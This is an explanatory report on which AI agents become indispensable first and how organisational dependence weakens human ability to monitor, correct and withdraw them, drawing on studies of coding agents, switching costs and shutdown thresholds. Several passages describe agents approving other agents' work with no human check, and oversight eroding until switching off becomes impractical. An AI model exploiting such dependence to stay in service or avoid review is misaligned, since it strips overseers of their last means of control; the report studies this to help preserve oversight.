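# Which AI agents become indispensable first, and what that does to human oversight

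## What does it mean for an AI agent to be indispensable?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes replies, an agent can also run code, send messages, change records or hand work to another agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, uses much the same definition. Organisations now give agents long stretches of work in software engineering, research and daily operations, and some would struggle to take that work back. This matters for human oversight because an overseer's last resort is to switch a system off, and an organisation loses that option if it cannot manage without the system.

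In late August 2025, for example, a team at OpenAI began a software product in an empty repository (the store that holds a project's code and history), with a rule that people would write none of the code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all of it, including the tests, the documentation and the scripts that maintain the repository. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that five months later the repository held about a million lines. By then, a team of three engineers, later seven, had steered roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) to completion. The team estimates that this took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product.

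If OpenAI switched those agents off tonight, the product would still run in the morning, because finished code runs without them. But when the first serious bug appeared, seven people would have to find it in a million lines that none of them wrote, in a repository the team organized for Codex to read first and people second. Reviews would mostly stop, because agents do nearly all of them and human review is optional. The background tasks that look for bad patterns in the code would stop too. The engineers spent every Friday on that work before automating it. If the team's estimate is right, new features would arrive at about a tenth of the old pace, and even more slowly while the engineers learned how their product works. This assumes the team has no other agent. A rival company's agent could probably take over much of the work within days, because the plans and design notes are text files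 in the repository.

### Dependence and the cost of removal

The *fallback* is whatever could do the work if the agent stopped: people, their skills and their tools. *Removal cost* is the output lost while the fallback takes over, plus the one-off cost of changing systems. *Dependence* is the state in which removing the agent would leave its user much worse off than if they had never adopted it. A dependent firm cannot simply return to where it started, because since adopting the agent it has let staff go, forgotten a procedure or built things that only the agent can maintain. If the OpenAI team lost its agents now, for example, it would have a large product that its engineers do not understand, instead of the much smaller one they would have had, and understood, without agents.

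An agent is *indispensable* when removing it would cost so much that the user keeps it running despite serious doubts about it. For example, an agent's failure might do $5 million of damage, all of which a timely shutdown would prevent. If shutting it down costs $1 million, the user gains on average by doing so once the chance of failure exceeds 20%. If shutting it down costs $4 million, the chance must exceed 80%. Evidence of a 50% chance of failure would therefore justify a shutdown in the first case but not in the second, even though the agent is the same.

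Dependence on an AI agent can be acceptable. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes the term "governable dependence" for reliance that people can observe, that suits their role, and that preserves the abilities the role still requires. Someone who must supervise the work or recover it after a failure needs to keep abilities that someone who only receives the result can safely lose.

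People can use an agent heavily without it being indispensable. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off access to the model for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had adopted it immediately. While they had access, 82% of their pull requests named Fable 5 as the model used. During the suspension, fewer than 1% did, and three quarters named Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. The share of pull requests that developers merged into their projects within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). After access returned, only 27% of their pull requests named Fable 5. These developers had used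 the model for most of their pull requests and could do without it, though three days is hardly long enough to become dependent.

People can do without a particular agent when another is ready to replace it. *Vendor dependence* is reliance on one supplier's agent, while *class dependence* is reliance on having some capable agent, whoever supplies it. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, warned that closed models may confine a bank to the supplier's own infrastructure, and that agents built to connect with many business tools could tie the bank more closely still. A bank can reduce this vendor dependence by using models it can download and run on its own machines. The FSB also observed that building generative AI models in-house costs so much that a bank must often choose between using outside models and going without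 generative AI. Once such a bank's operations rely on the technology, it can change suppliers but cannot easily stop using generative AI. This is class dependence, and a contract with a second supplier does not reduce it.

An agent can do vital work and still be easy to replace. The Financial Stability Board defines a critical service as one whose failure could significantly impair a financial firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. It adds that services with ready substitutes may be less critical.

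### Testing for indispensability

The most direct test is to take the agent away and see what happens. Hua's study is one such test, and its limits are typical. Other agents remained available, and Anthropic supplied both the lost model and its main replacement, so the result only concerns dependence on a single model. The measure also had little room to change, because developers were already merging about 93% of their pull requests within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% had been merged by the developers who wrote them, so a decline in quality might not have shown. The result of such a test can depend on what is measured. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes research on Italy's ban of ChatGPT that found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of developers' output, but a notable drop in the number of issues (bug reports and requests) they closed.

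A short removal is even weaker evidence of whether an agent is indispensable, because most people can wait an hour for it to return. Claude Status' *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2026), Anthropic's log of an outage on 29 September, records errors from 14:00 UTC and the recovery of most services by 14:59.

Another approach is to ask what users would give up to keep the agent. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, found some evidence by accident. It paid experienced programmers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. A growing share of developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The ban covered every AI tool, so this is a sign of class dependence, which fits with how easily Hua's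 developers changed models. Lower pay also explains some of the refusals, since METR's earlier study had offered $150 an hour. Because the developers with the most to lose from working without AI were the most likely to stay away, METR now considers its new estimate of AI's effect on productivity unreliable.

Users vary widely in how much they value AI chatbots. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026 and offered each a sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month. Users would have wanted $124.50 on average, but half would have accepted about $11 or less, and 12% refused even $500. Valuations did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which again suggests that the tools can replace one another.

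This test is weak because it measures how much people want a tool, which can differ from how much they need it. METR's earlier experiment found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced developers 19% slower, and METR warns that developers' estimates of their speed can be quite unreliable. The survey answers were hypothetical, covered a single month and came from consumers. An employee might accept $11 to give up a tool that their employer's billing depends on.

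The remaining test is whether there is a working fallback. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which sets out a framework for keeping services going when AI fails, counts a human fallback only if the firm staffs it, keeps its people competent to work without the AI, and exercises it often enough to keep it viable. If the manual process has deteriorated, the paper calls the fallback "fictional", even if it still exists in the firm's records. A fallback need not match normal service. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI agents, suggests a defined minimum that is enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies.

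A drill can, however, make an organization look less dependent on an agent than it is. Staff who manage without the agent for a morning, with notice, may not manage for a month. A second AI agent may pass as a fallback for the first, but the organization then depends just as much on AI agents as a class. A fallback can also work but cost so much that no manager would use it, so the results of a successful drill need to include the fallback's cost.

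### Who acts and who looks

Two organisations can use the same agent but stand to lose very different amounts without it. The difference depends largely on the *deployment pattern*, meaning the kind of work the agent does and how much it does before a person looks at it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025) offers a way to order these patterns. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it sets out five levels based on the user's role.

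| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Takes a share of the tasks | Edit the plan, take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Pause it, comment, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs consent | Approve, refuse, supply passwords |
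| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Read the logs, use an emergency off-switch |

An agent that works alongside a person belongs at level 1 or 2. A programmer, for example, accepts or rejects its suggestions line by line, or divides a task with it, and sees most of what it does. If the agent disappeared, the programmer would still be there and would know the state of the work.

Background work is mostly at levels 3 and 4. A person describes a task, leaves, and comes back to a result. Lopopolo's team regularly saw single Codex runs last more than six hours, often while the engineers slept. The person judges a finished product and may know little about how the agent made it.

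When an agent runs on a schedule, nobody has to ask it to start. The OpenAI team's clean-up tasks work this way, at level 4 or close to level 5. Anthropic found agents routinely checking the health of computer systems and sending meeting reminders, work that scored high for autonomy and low for risk. Such chores are easy to forget, and an organisation may not discover that it relies on one until it stops.

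Teams of agents complicate the scale, because the Knight paper allows a "user" to be another AI. A coding agent that waits for approval is at level 4, but if the approver is also an agent, no person has checked its work. In the OpenAI team, Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents and revises until they all approve. Each agent has an attentive user, but for the humans the arrangement is often closer to level 5.

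Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability. Anthropic's data suggest that users also strongly influence the level. People new to Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions; by their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Many had therefore switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. An agent's autonomy can thus rise by a level or two after an organisation adopts it, without anyone having decided that it should.

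### Monitoring, correcting and withdrawing

Oversight here means being able to *monitor* an agent (see what it does), *correct* it (fix what it does) and *withdraw* it (take it out of service). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes meaningful oversight as the ability to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. "Override" covers both correction and withdrawal, but it helps to separate them because an organisation can lose the ability to do one and keep the other.

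A Level 5 agent is designed so that the user can read its activity logs and press the off-switch but cannot change its course. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI wears down the mental abilities that oversight requires. If so, correction can also fail because a supervisor with the full record on screen can no longer spot the mistake in it. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that rollbacks and emergency switches may not help once an agent has taken an irreversible action. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the nearly one million actions in its sample as irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

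Monitoring can also fail. A scheduled agent may be easy to switch off, but if nobody reads its logs, people may not learn that they have a reason to.

Withdrawal fails less visibly, since the off switch may work perfectly. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They add that retained expertise, independent fallbacks and tested handover procedures can make intervention easier.

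The OpenAI team has good visibility into Codex's work because the repository keeps the code, the plans and a log of decisions. Correction already depends on Codex, because when it struggles, the engineers work out what is missing and have Codex write the fix. OpenAI owns the agent and could withdraw it at any moment, but it would then immediately need people who could maintain a million lines of unfamiliar code.

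## How does ordinary use turn into dependence?

The OpenAI team committed to agents at the start by ruling that people would write no code. Other organisations can reach the same position gradually, without choosing it. A firm rearranges some of its work around an agent, takes on more work because the agent is fast, leaves a few posts unfilled, and promises customers a pace that only the agent can keep up. Each step may be sensible by itself, but each also makes the agent harder to remove.

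### When is it worth stopping an agent?

As the earlier shutdown example showed, stopping a suspect agent is worthwhile on average when the chance of a real fault exceeds R/H, where R is the removal cost and H is the harm that stopping the agent would prevent. This threshold can rise as a firm comes to depend on its agent.

The table gives an example with invented figures. A firm produces output worth $1 million a month with an agent's help, and the suspected fault would cause $5 million of harm.

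| Illustration | Early use | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost when the agent stops | 10% | 60% |
| Time to recover | One month at that level, then back to normal | Even recovery over six months |
| Value of lost output | $0.1m | $1.8m |
| One-off switching cost | None | $0.2m |
| Removal cost (R) | $0.1m | $2m |
| Harm if the fault is real (H) | $5m | $5m |
| Threshold of suspicion (R/H) | 2% | 40% |

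In the later case, the loss starts at 60% and falls evenly to zero over six months, so it averages 30%, or 1.8 months of output in total. Early on, a 10% suspicion would give the firm ample reason to stop the agent, but later the firm would keep it running despite the same suspicion.

The threshold rises only if R grows faster than H. A fault can do more damage as a firm gives an agent more work, which lowers the threshold. But here R has grown twentyfold, so H would have to reach $100 million to bring the threshold back to 2%. The threshold also depends on who suffers the harm. If customers or the public bore $4 million of the $5 million, a firm that counted only its own losses would weigh $1 million against a removal cost of $2 million and keep running an agent it knew to be faulty.

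A high threshold also gives customers less reason to look for faults. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a supplier that decides how much to reduce an AI system's risks and a customer that decides how closely to monitor it. Evidence of harm helps the customer get compensation or credibly threaten to leave, but it is less useful when switching costs are high. In the paper's worked example, raising the switching cost from 1 to 9 (in the model's own units) cuts monitoring from 0.10 to 0.03. The probability of harm rises from 27% to 37%, because the supplier does less to prevent harm when detection is less likely. The parameters are assumed, so only the direction of these changes is informative. The model also leaves out the benefit of monitoring a system to correct its mistakes, which is a good reason to monitor even when the customer cannot leave.

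### Workflows built around the agent

An agent first has to fit into existing work, but over time the work changes to suit it. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) lists what can build up around a coding agent: proprietary interfaces, data and context arranged in a particular way, altered development processes, skills staff have acquired, and complementary tools. Firms have long depended on the software they run, and with coding agents they can also come to depend on a particular way of producing it.

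Economists call the resulting expense a switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, say a buyer faces one when changing sellers means repeating an investment specific to the current seller, such as equipment, training or a working relationship. Such costs can influence even large buyers. In one study they review, US federal agencies that bought mainframe computers in the 1970s tended to stay with their existing vendor, even after controlling for other reasons to prefer it.

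Switching costs also affect prices, which could speed up dependence on agents. In the simplest model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, two identical sellers compete for one customer over two periods and cannot commit to later prices. If changing sellers costs the customer s, the seller that wins the customer can charge almost s above cost in the second period. Both sellers foresee this, so competition drives the first-period price down to s below cost. The customer pays the same in total as without switching costs. But when customers can choose how much to buy, they buy too much while the price is low and too little afterwards. A company that buys an agent at a low initial price would hand over more work than it would at the long-run price, and it would already have reorganised that work by the time the price rose.

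Firms can lower some of these barriers to switching. If a firm occasionally uses a second agent, it can later switch to that agent without having to learn it first, although it would still have to move its records. Portable records make that move easier. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that what an AI assistant has learned about a consumer makes it harder to switch providers, and that switching is easier where people can take this history with them. The same should be true of an agent's notes on how a firm handles unusual orders. To go back to human work, a firm also needs procedures and screens that a person can still use.

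### More output than people can handle

Suppose ten clerks can process 1,000 insurance claims a week. Their firm adopts an agent and expands to 2,500 a week. All ten clerks stay and remain as skilled as before. If the agent stops, they can still process only 1,000, so the firm loses 60% of its output. Growth alone has produced the situation in the later column of the table.

The work agents have already done can make them harder to remove. A firm that has used agents to build more products or sign more customers has to keep maintaining those products and serving those customers. If it loses the agents, it has less capacity for new work and more existing work to look after, as the OpenAI team would find with its million lines of code.

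*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) explains why the volume of agents' work might outgrow people's ability to check it. In the paper's model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of checking the result falls more slowly because it depends on experts' time and on how long mistakes take to show. A firm could limit its agents to what its people can check, but in the model, competition pushes firms to use unchecked work. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how quickly any particular industry will reach that point.

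Requiring human approval slows this mechanism. If a clerk must approve every claim, the firm cannot handle more claims than its clerks can approve, so losing the agent is less disruptive. Firms want to remove this limit because it reduces what they gain from the agent. A second AI model can do the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that similar models tend to miss the same errors. The firm would also depend on AI for both jobs. A more cautious firm could give up some growth to keep the agent easier to remove. It would limit volume to what its staff could manage without the agent in an emergency, perhaps by handling urgent claims and postponing the rest.

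### Staff and skills that nobody replaces

When employees leave, a firm with a capable agent may see little reason to replace them. This mainly makes recovery slower. If the firm in the illustration had to recruit and train people first, and so needed twelve months to recover instead of six, its lost output would double to $3.6 million. R would be $3.8 million and the threshold 76%.

Catalini and colleagues describe a "Missing Junior Loop": automating entry-level work removes the practice that turns people into experts. A firm that automates this work gets more output now but will have fewer people able to check it later. Experienced staff may speed up the process, because their corrections become training data for the systems that replace them. The firm might not notice a problem for some years, since its senior staff are still there.

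One firm can escape this dependence by hiring experts trained elsewhere. If the whole industry has cut its junior posts, that stops working and all its firms face class dependence. Catalini and colleagues suggest having juniors check agents' work under supervision, study past failures and practise on difficult simulated cases. They also think AI-based practice could shorten the time it takes to become an expert. Even then, an industry that has already lost its experts would need someone to judge whether the new ones are competent. Rebuilding expertise is therefore likely to take longer than writing a new manual or connecting a different agent.

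### Rivals who keep going

A firm that stops using its agent while its rivals keep theirs loses customers as well as output, and some of those customers will not come back. If the firm in the illustration recovers after six months but remains 5% smaller for another two years, its removal cost increases by $1.2 million and the threshold rises from 40% to 64%.

Widespread adoption can also make an agent more useful and its alternatives less so. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models buyers who choose in turn between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Some buyers naturally prefer one and some the other, and they arrive in random order. Both technologies gain users for a while, but once chance puts one far enough ahead, it becomes the better choice even for buyers who naturally prefer the other, and everyone chooses it from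 then on.

A technology can win even if its rival would be better once widely adopted. Puffert's *Path Dependence* adapts an example from Arthur's work. One technique gives its first user a payoff of 10, and the payoff rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Its rival starts at 4 but gains 3 with every ten. Each would reach 13 after 30 adoptions, and beyond that the rival would be ahead. But every new user compares a payoff of at least 10 with one of 4, so nobody ever starts using the rival.

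Agents and human-run work could compete in a similar way. As more firms use agents, suppliers have more reason to design software for agents, and fewer people learn to do the work by hand. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's model to this situation. In its version, the benefit of delegating to AI is P/C + r × n, where P is the success rate, C is the effort required, n is the number of people who delegate, and r is the advantage each of them adds. The paper argues that P falls beyond some level of adoption, because errors spread and people get worse at spotting them.

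People may keep delegating even then. Suppose C is 0.5 and P falls from 0.9 to 0.7, so P/C drops from 1.8 to 1.4. If wider adoption raises r × n from 0.2 to 0.8 over the same period, the total benefit still rises from 2.0 to 2.2, so each person has a reason to continue even though the work is getting worse.

A single firm can do little about this mechanism, but a rule that also binds its rivals can help. If a regulator stops the same agent everywhere at once, the firms that used it don't fall behind one another, though they may all then compete for the same few experienced workers. Liability for harm to others would also lower the threshold, because the firm would count more of H as its own loss.

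In Arthur's model, a small subsidy to the losing technology has no effect after the other has won, so support for human-run work would have to come while people are still doing it. Arthur also describes markets that two technologies share. In cotton spinning, a machine called the mule survived alongside the more efficient ring frame until the 1920s because it could spin a wider range of cotton. People may likewise keep working alongside agents by taking the cases that agents handle badly, and they would then be available as part of a fallback.

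### Collingridge's dilemma

Dependence is easiest to limit when a firm knows least about its agent. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described the general problem in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) summarizes his argument that early in a technology's life, people could control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see the pollution, society was organized around cars.

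The R/H model shows how a firm can miss its chance to stop an agent. Suppose that in the first month the operator has only a vague worry and puts the probability of a serious fault at 1%. The threshold for stopping it is 2%, so the agent stays. Two years later, a run of unexplained errors has raised the estimate to 30%, but the threshold has risen to 40%, so the agent stays again. The operator has followed the rule correctly both times, even though the later estimate is fifteen times the level that would have justified a stop at the beginning.

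Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and cheaply, and whose costs are small and easy to eliminate. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost", which is close to R. He also listed features that make a technology inflexible, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure. An agent has few of these for its customer. A firm can often start using one in days and pay for it as it goes. Most of the inflexibility comes from how the firm then changes itself, which it can partly control.

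Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that someone who cannot predict any harms cannot tell how much to spend on it. A firm could pay for years to keep an alternative that it never needs. But Croy also points out that people are rarely completely ignorant of a technology's effects. In 1990 people could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars. Firms adopting agents can likewise learn from earlier automation and from other firms' failures. Croy concludes that developers should pursue several options and make sure at least some are easy to correct. For a firm, this might mean handing most of a task to an agent while people keep doing the rest.

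### Is lock-in overstated?

Economists disagree about how often lock-in does real damage. The classic example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly beat the faster Dvorak layout only because typists had already learned it. According to Puffert, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis showed that the boldest claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments. They cited other studies that put its advantage at no more than 2% to 6%, which may not be enough to justify retraining.

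Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three situations that people tend to confuse. An early choice may last and still be as good as any other. It may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known. Or people may choose or keep an option when they could know that a better one is available and worth the cost of switching. Only the last is an avoidable error, and they doubt it is common, because whoever arranges the switch can profit from it. For example, the owner of a better product can sell it below cost until enough people have adopted it.

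Much dependence on agents probably involves no error of this sort. A firm whose agent does better work than its staff did, at a lower price, would be foolish to give it up just to feel independent. But oversight can suffer even when nobody has made a mistake. Puffert replies to Liebowitz and Margolis that people often cannot foresee how a new technology will turn out. A firm that adopted an agent for good reasons may still discover a fault when removing the agent would already cost $2 million. The remedy of selling below cost also works better for a rival agent than for human work, because a company can profit from promoting its own agent. Nobody owns the practice of processing claims by hand, so nobody has the same reason to subsidise it.

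Switching from one agent to another may be fairly easy. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that relying on AI suppliers binds a firm less than relying on traditional business software, because several suppliers offer comparable models and the firm can take its code elsewhere. Falling prices also make it affordable to keep a second agent in use. Catalini and colleagues add that agents can do much of the work of switching themselves, by converting data, testing connections and running the old and new systems side by side. Lock-in would then last only where a firm cannot export some of its data or where its business partners refuse to move.

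In the illustration, suppose a rival agent could restore the firm's output evenly over half a month. The firm would lose $0.15 million of output and pay the $0.2 million switching cost, so R would be $0.35 million and the threshold would fall from 40% to 7%.

This works only if the rival doesn't have the same fault. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that many industries rely on the same few model providers, so a single failure could affect all of them and leave some users with no workable alternative. If the firm has to distrust every available agent, its threshold returns to 40%. Competition among suppliers may also increase dependence on agents as a class, since cheaper agents make human work look more expensive.

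### What predicts early adoption and difficult removal

The reasons to adopt an agent early differ from the reasons it becomes hard to remove. The following seven properties can be used to compare fields of work.

| Property | Question to ask about the work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap checking | Can someone quickly tell whether the result is right? | Early adoption |
| Reversible errors | Can people undo a mistake at little cost? | Early adoption |
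| Digital tools | Can an agent do the work through existing software? | Early adoption |
| High value | Is the work slow or expensive when people do it? | Early adoption |
| Speed | Must the work happen faster than people can do it? | Difficult removal |
| Volume | Is there more work than the available people could handle? | Difficult removal |
| No fallback | Does the organisation lack people, skills or tools to take over? | Difficult removal |

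Some historical evidence supports ease of checking as a predictor of early adoption. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely used generative AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds. The case for the other three predictors is mostly common sense. A firm risks less by experimenting if it can undo the mistakes, it can connect an agent easily if the work already happens in software, and it will make more effort to connect one if the work is expensive.

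Even in a field with all four of these properties, agents can be easy to give up. A small business that uses an agent to draft its posters could go back to a designer, or to plainer posters, without much harm. A firm might be slower to let an agent block attacks on its network, because a wrong decision could cut off customers. But once it did, it might be unable to go back if attacks came too fast for people to answer.

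Agents will probably become indispensable first in work that has both the properties that favor early adoption and those that make removal difficult. Early adoption can also make removal harder. When an agent's work is easy to check and its mistakes are reversible, a firm has little reason to limit how much it does. The volume of work can then grow until people could no longer take over. The firm may then be unable to stop relying on the agent, even if it can reverse any single action the agent has taken.

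## Why did software engineering come to rely on agents first?

Software engineering has all four properties that favour early adoption: programmers can check results easily, they can reverse mistakes, the work already happens on computers, and human labour is expensive. Software accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's study of agent use. At some firms, agents now produce more code than the engineers could write by hand, and high volume is one of the properties that make an agent hard to remove.

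### What makes code suitable for agents

On GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, a developer can assign a written request to an agent as they would to a colleague. According to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the agent then starts a computer in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the project's tests and submits a draft pull request. The developer can then merge the change or ask for revisions.

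Tests make it practical to rely on agents for software engineering. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and checks whether the result is correct. Running one takes very little time or compute, so an agent can catch many of its own mistakes before a person looks. Tests also let researchers measure progress. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark, gives a model a real bug report and checks whether its fix passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models' scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. But a test catches only the kind of mistake that someone thought to test for, so a change can pass every test and still be wrong.

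Mistakes in code are also easy to reverse. Programmers record their work in commits, which are small bundles of changes, and a version-control system lets them undo any commit. A bad change does little harm if someone notices it before the software runs. Once the software has run, undoing the commit repairs the code but does not bring back customer records that the faulty version deleted.

An agent can use the same files and commands as a programmer, and Anthropic's records suggest that this matters a great deal. The amount of code each of its engineers merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting snippets for engineers to copy and paste. Programmers' time is also expensive. METR paid the experienced developers in its first trial $150 an hour.

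The people who build agents are mostly programmers, so they could try the agents on their own work first and improve them when they failed. OpenAI's usage paper, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), describes Codex use inside the company as nearly universal, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that all the figures come from OpenAI. Even there, adoption took time. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), ChatGPT remained the company's default work tool for the first few months after Codex came out.

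Codex has since spread to other professions. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users. Developers were still the largest group, but other knowledge workers made up about 20% and were growing in number more than three times as fast. Adoption is lower and more uneven outside OpenAI, so the company's own use is a poor guide to how much a typical firm relies on agents.

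### How much code do agents write?

Companies and surveys give very different answers, partly because they count different things.

| Whose code | Date | AI share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude |
| Anthropic, leaders' estimate | 2026 | 90% or more | Also includes scripts and experimental code |
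| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| Sonar's survey of 1,149 professionals | 2025 | 42% | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted, by respondents' own estimates |
| Public projects on GitHub | Early 2026 | Over 5% | Commits that Claude Code signed or authored |

Anthropic's share was in the low single digits before it released Claude Code in February 2025. The company considers its 80% figure conservative, because it cannot trace all of Claude's code and some of the remainder comes from other automatic tools. Such figures can vary a lot depending on what they include. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was already writing 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that this held for only a minority of teams, and that the share of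 merged lines across the whole company was then closer to 50%.

Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Google's share has also risen fast, from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which also reports the Sonar survey, nobody has measured the share across the industry. The GitHub figure comes from Demirer and colleagues, who call it almost certainly an undercount. It covers only one agent, and developers often commit an agent's work under their own names.

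Some people have stopped writing code. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, told followers in January 2026 that he had written none for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). He is not a typical programmer, since he runs the team that makes the tool.

None of these shares measures dependence. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. With an agent, she might still write 100 lines while the agent adds 400, or she might write 20 while the agent writes 80. The agent's share is 80% either way. If the agent disappeared, she would lose 400 lines a day in the first case and none in the second, provided she could still work at her old pace.

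Anthropic looks more like the first case. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so a return to the old pace would remove seven eighths of the lines. Anthropic warns that eight times "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code. Nobody would have done some of the extra work without Claude, either. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. If Anthropic lost Claude, it would keep those fixes but go back to leaving such jobs undone.

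By October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, no longer considered the share of AI-written code a relevant measure. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports that the company now tracks productivity and quality instead.

### More code, but not much more software

Demirer and colleagues studied how much of the extra code turns into finished software. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on who used its coding tools, covering more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools. The first generation, autocomplete, dates from 2022 and suggests code as a programmer types. Interactive agents, which arrived in early 2025, write and edit code while a developer watches. Autonomous agents, which followed a few months later, take a whole task and return a pull request.

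The study matches each developer who adopted a tool with one who never did and who was similarly active on the same date a year earlier. It uses the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 may have been using AI privately. The estimated effect is the percentage change in the adopter's weekly output from their own average before adoption, minus the percentage change in the matched developer's output. For example, if an adopter went from 10 commits a week to 22 while the match went from 10 to 11, the estimated effect would be +110%.

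The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds them up for a developer who uses all three kinds of tool.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
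| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate | +30% |

In the paper's rounded figures, autocomplete raises commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brings the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brings it to 180%. Releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rise by only about 30%. The paper has no separate estimate of autonomous agents' effect on releases because these agents could not publish releases themselves.

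People may adopt a tool just as they are getting busy, which would make it look more useful than it is. The same analysis, run on two products without AI, tests for this. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed a burst of activity but no lasting gain. Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a lasting effect of 23%. Some of that may be a real benefit of Docker, but even if busy periods caused all of it, they could explain only a small part of the 109% effect for interactive agents.

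The averages combine very different effects across developers and agents. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active, who are probably a better guide to full-time programmers. The estimated effect on releases comes from a small group, because most developers had published none before adoption and the authors had to leave them out. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and Codex were close to zero.

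All of this evidence is about tools that people adopted by the end of 2025. Early Claude Code users' gains rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, that November. Current agents are much more capable, so their effects are probably larger, but the study cannot show whether software releases have caught up with commits.

### Why people became the bottleneck

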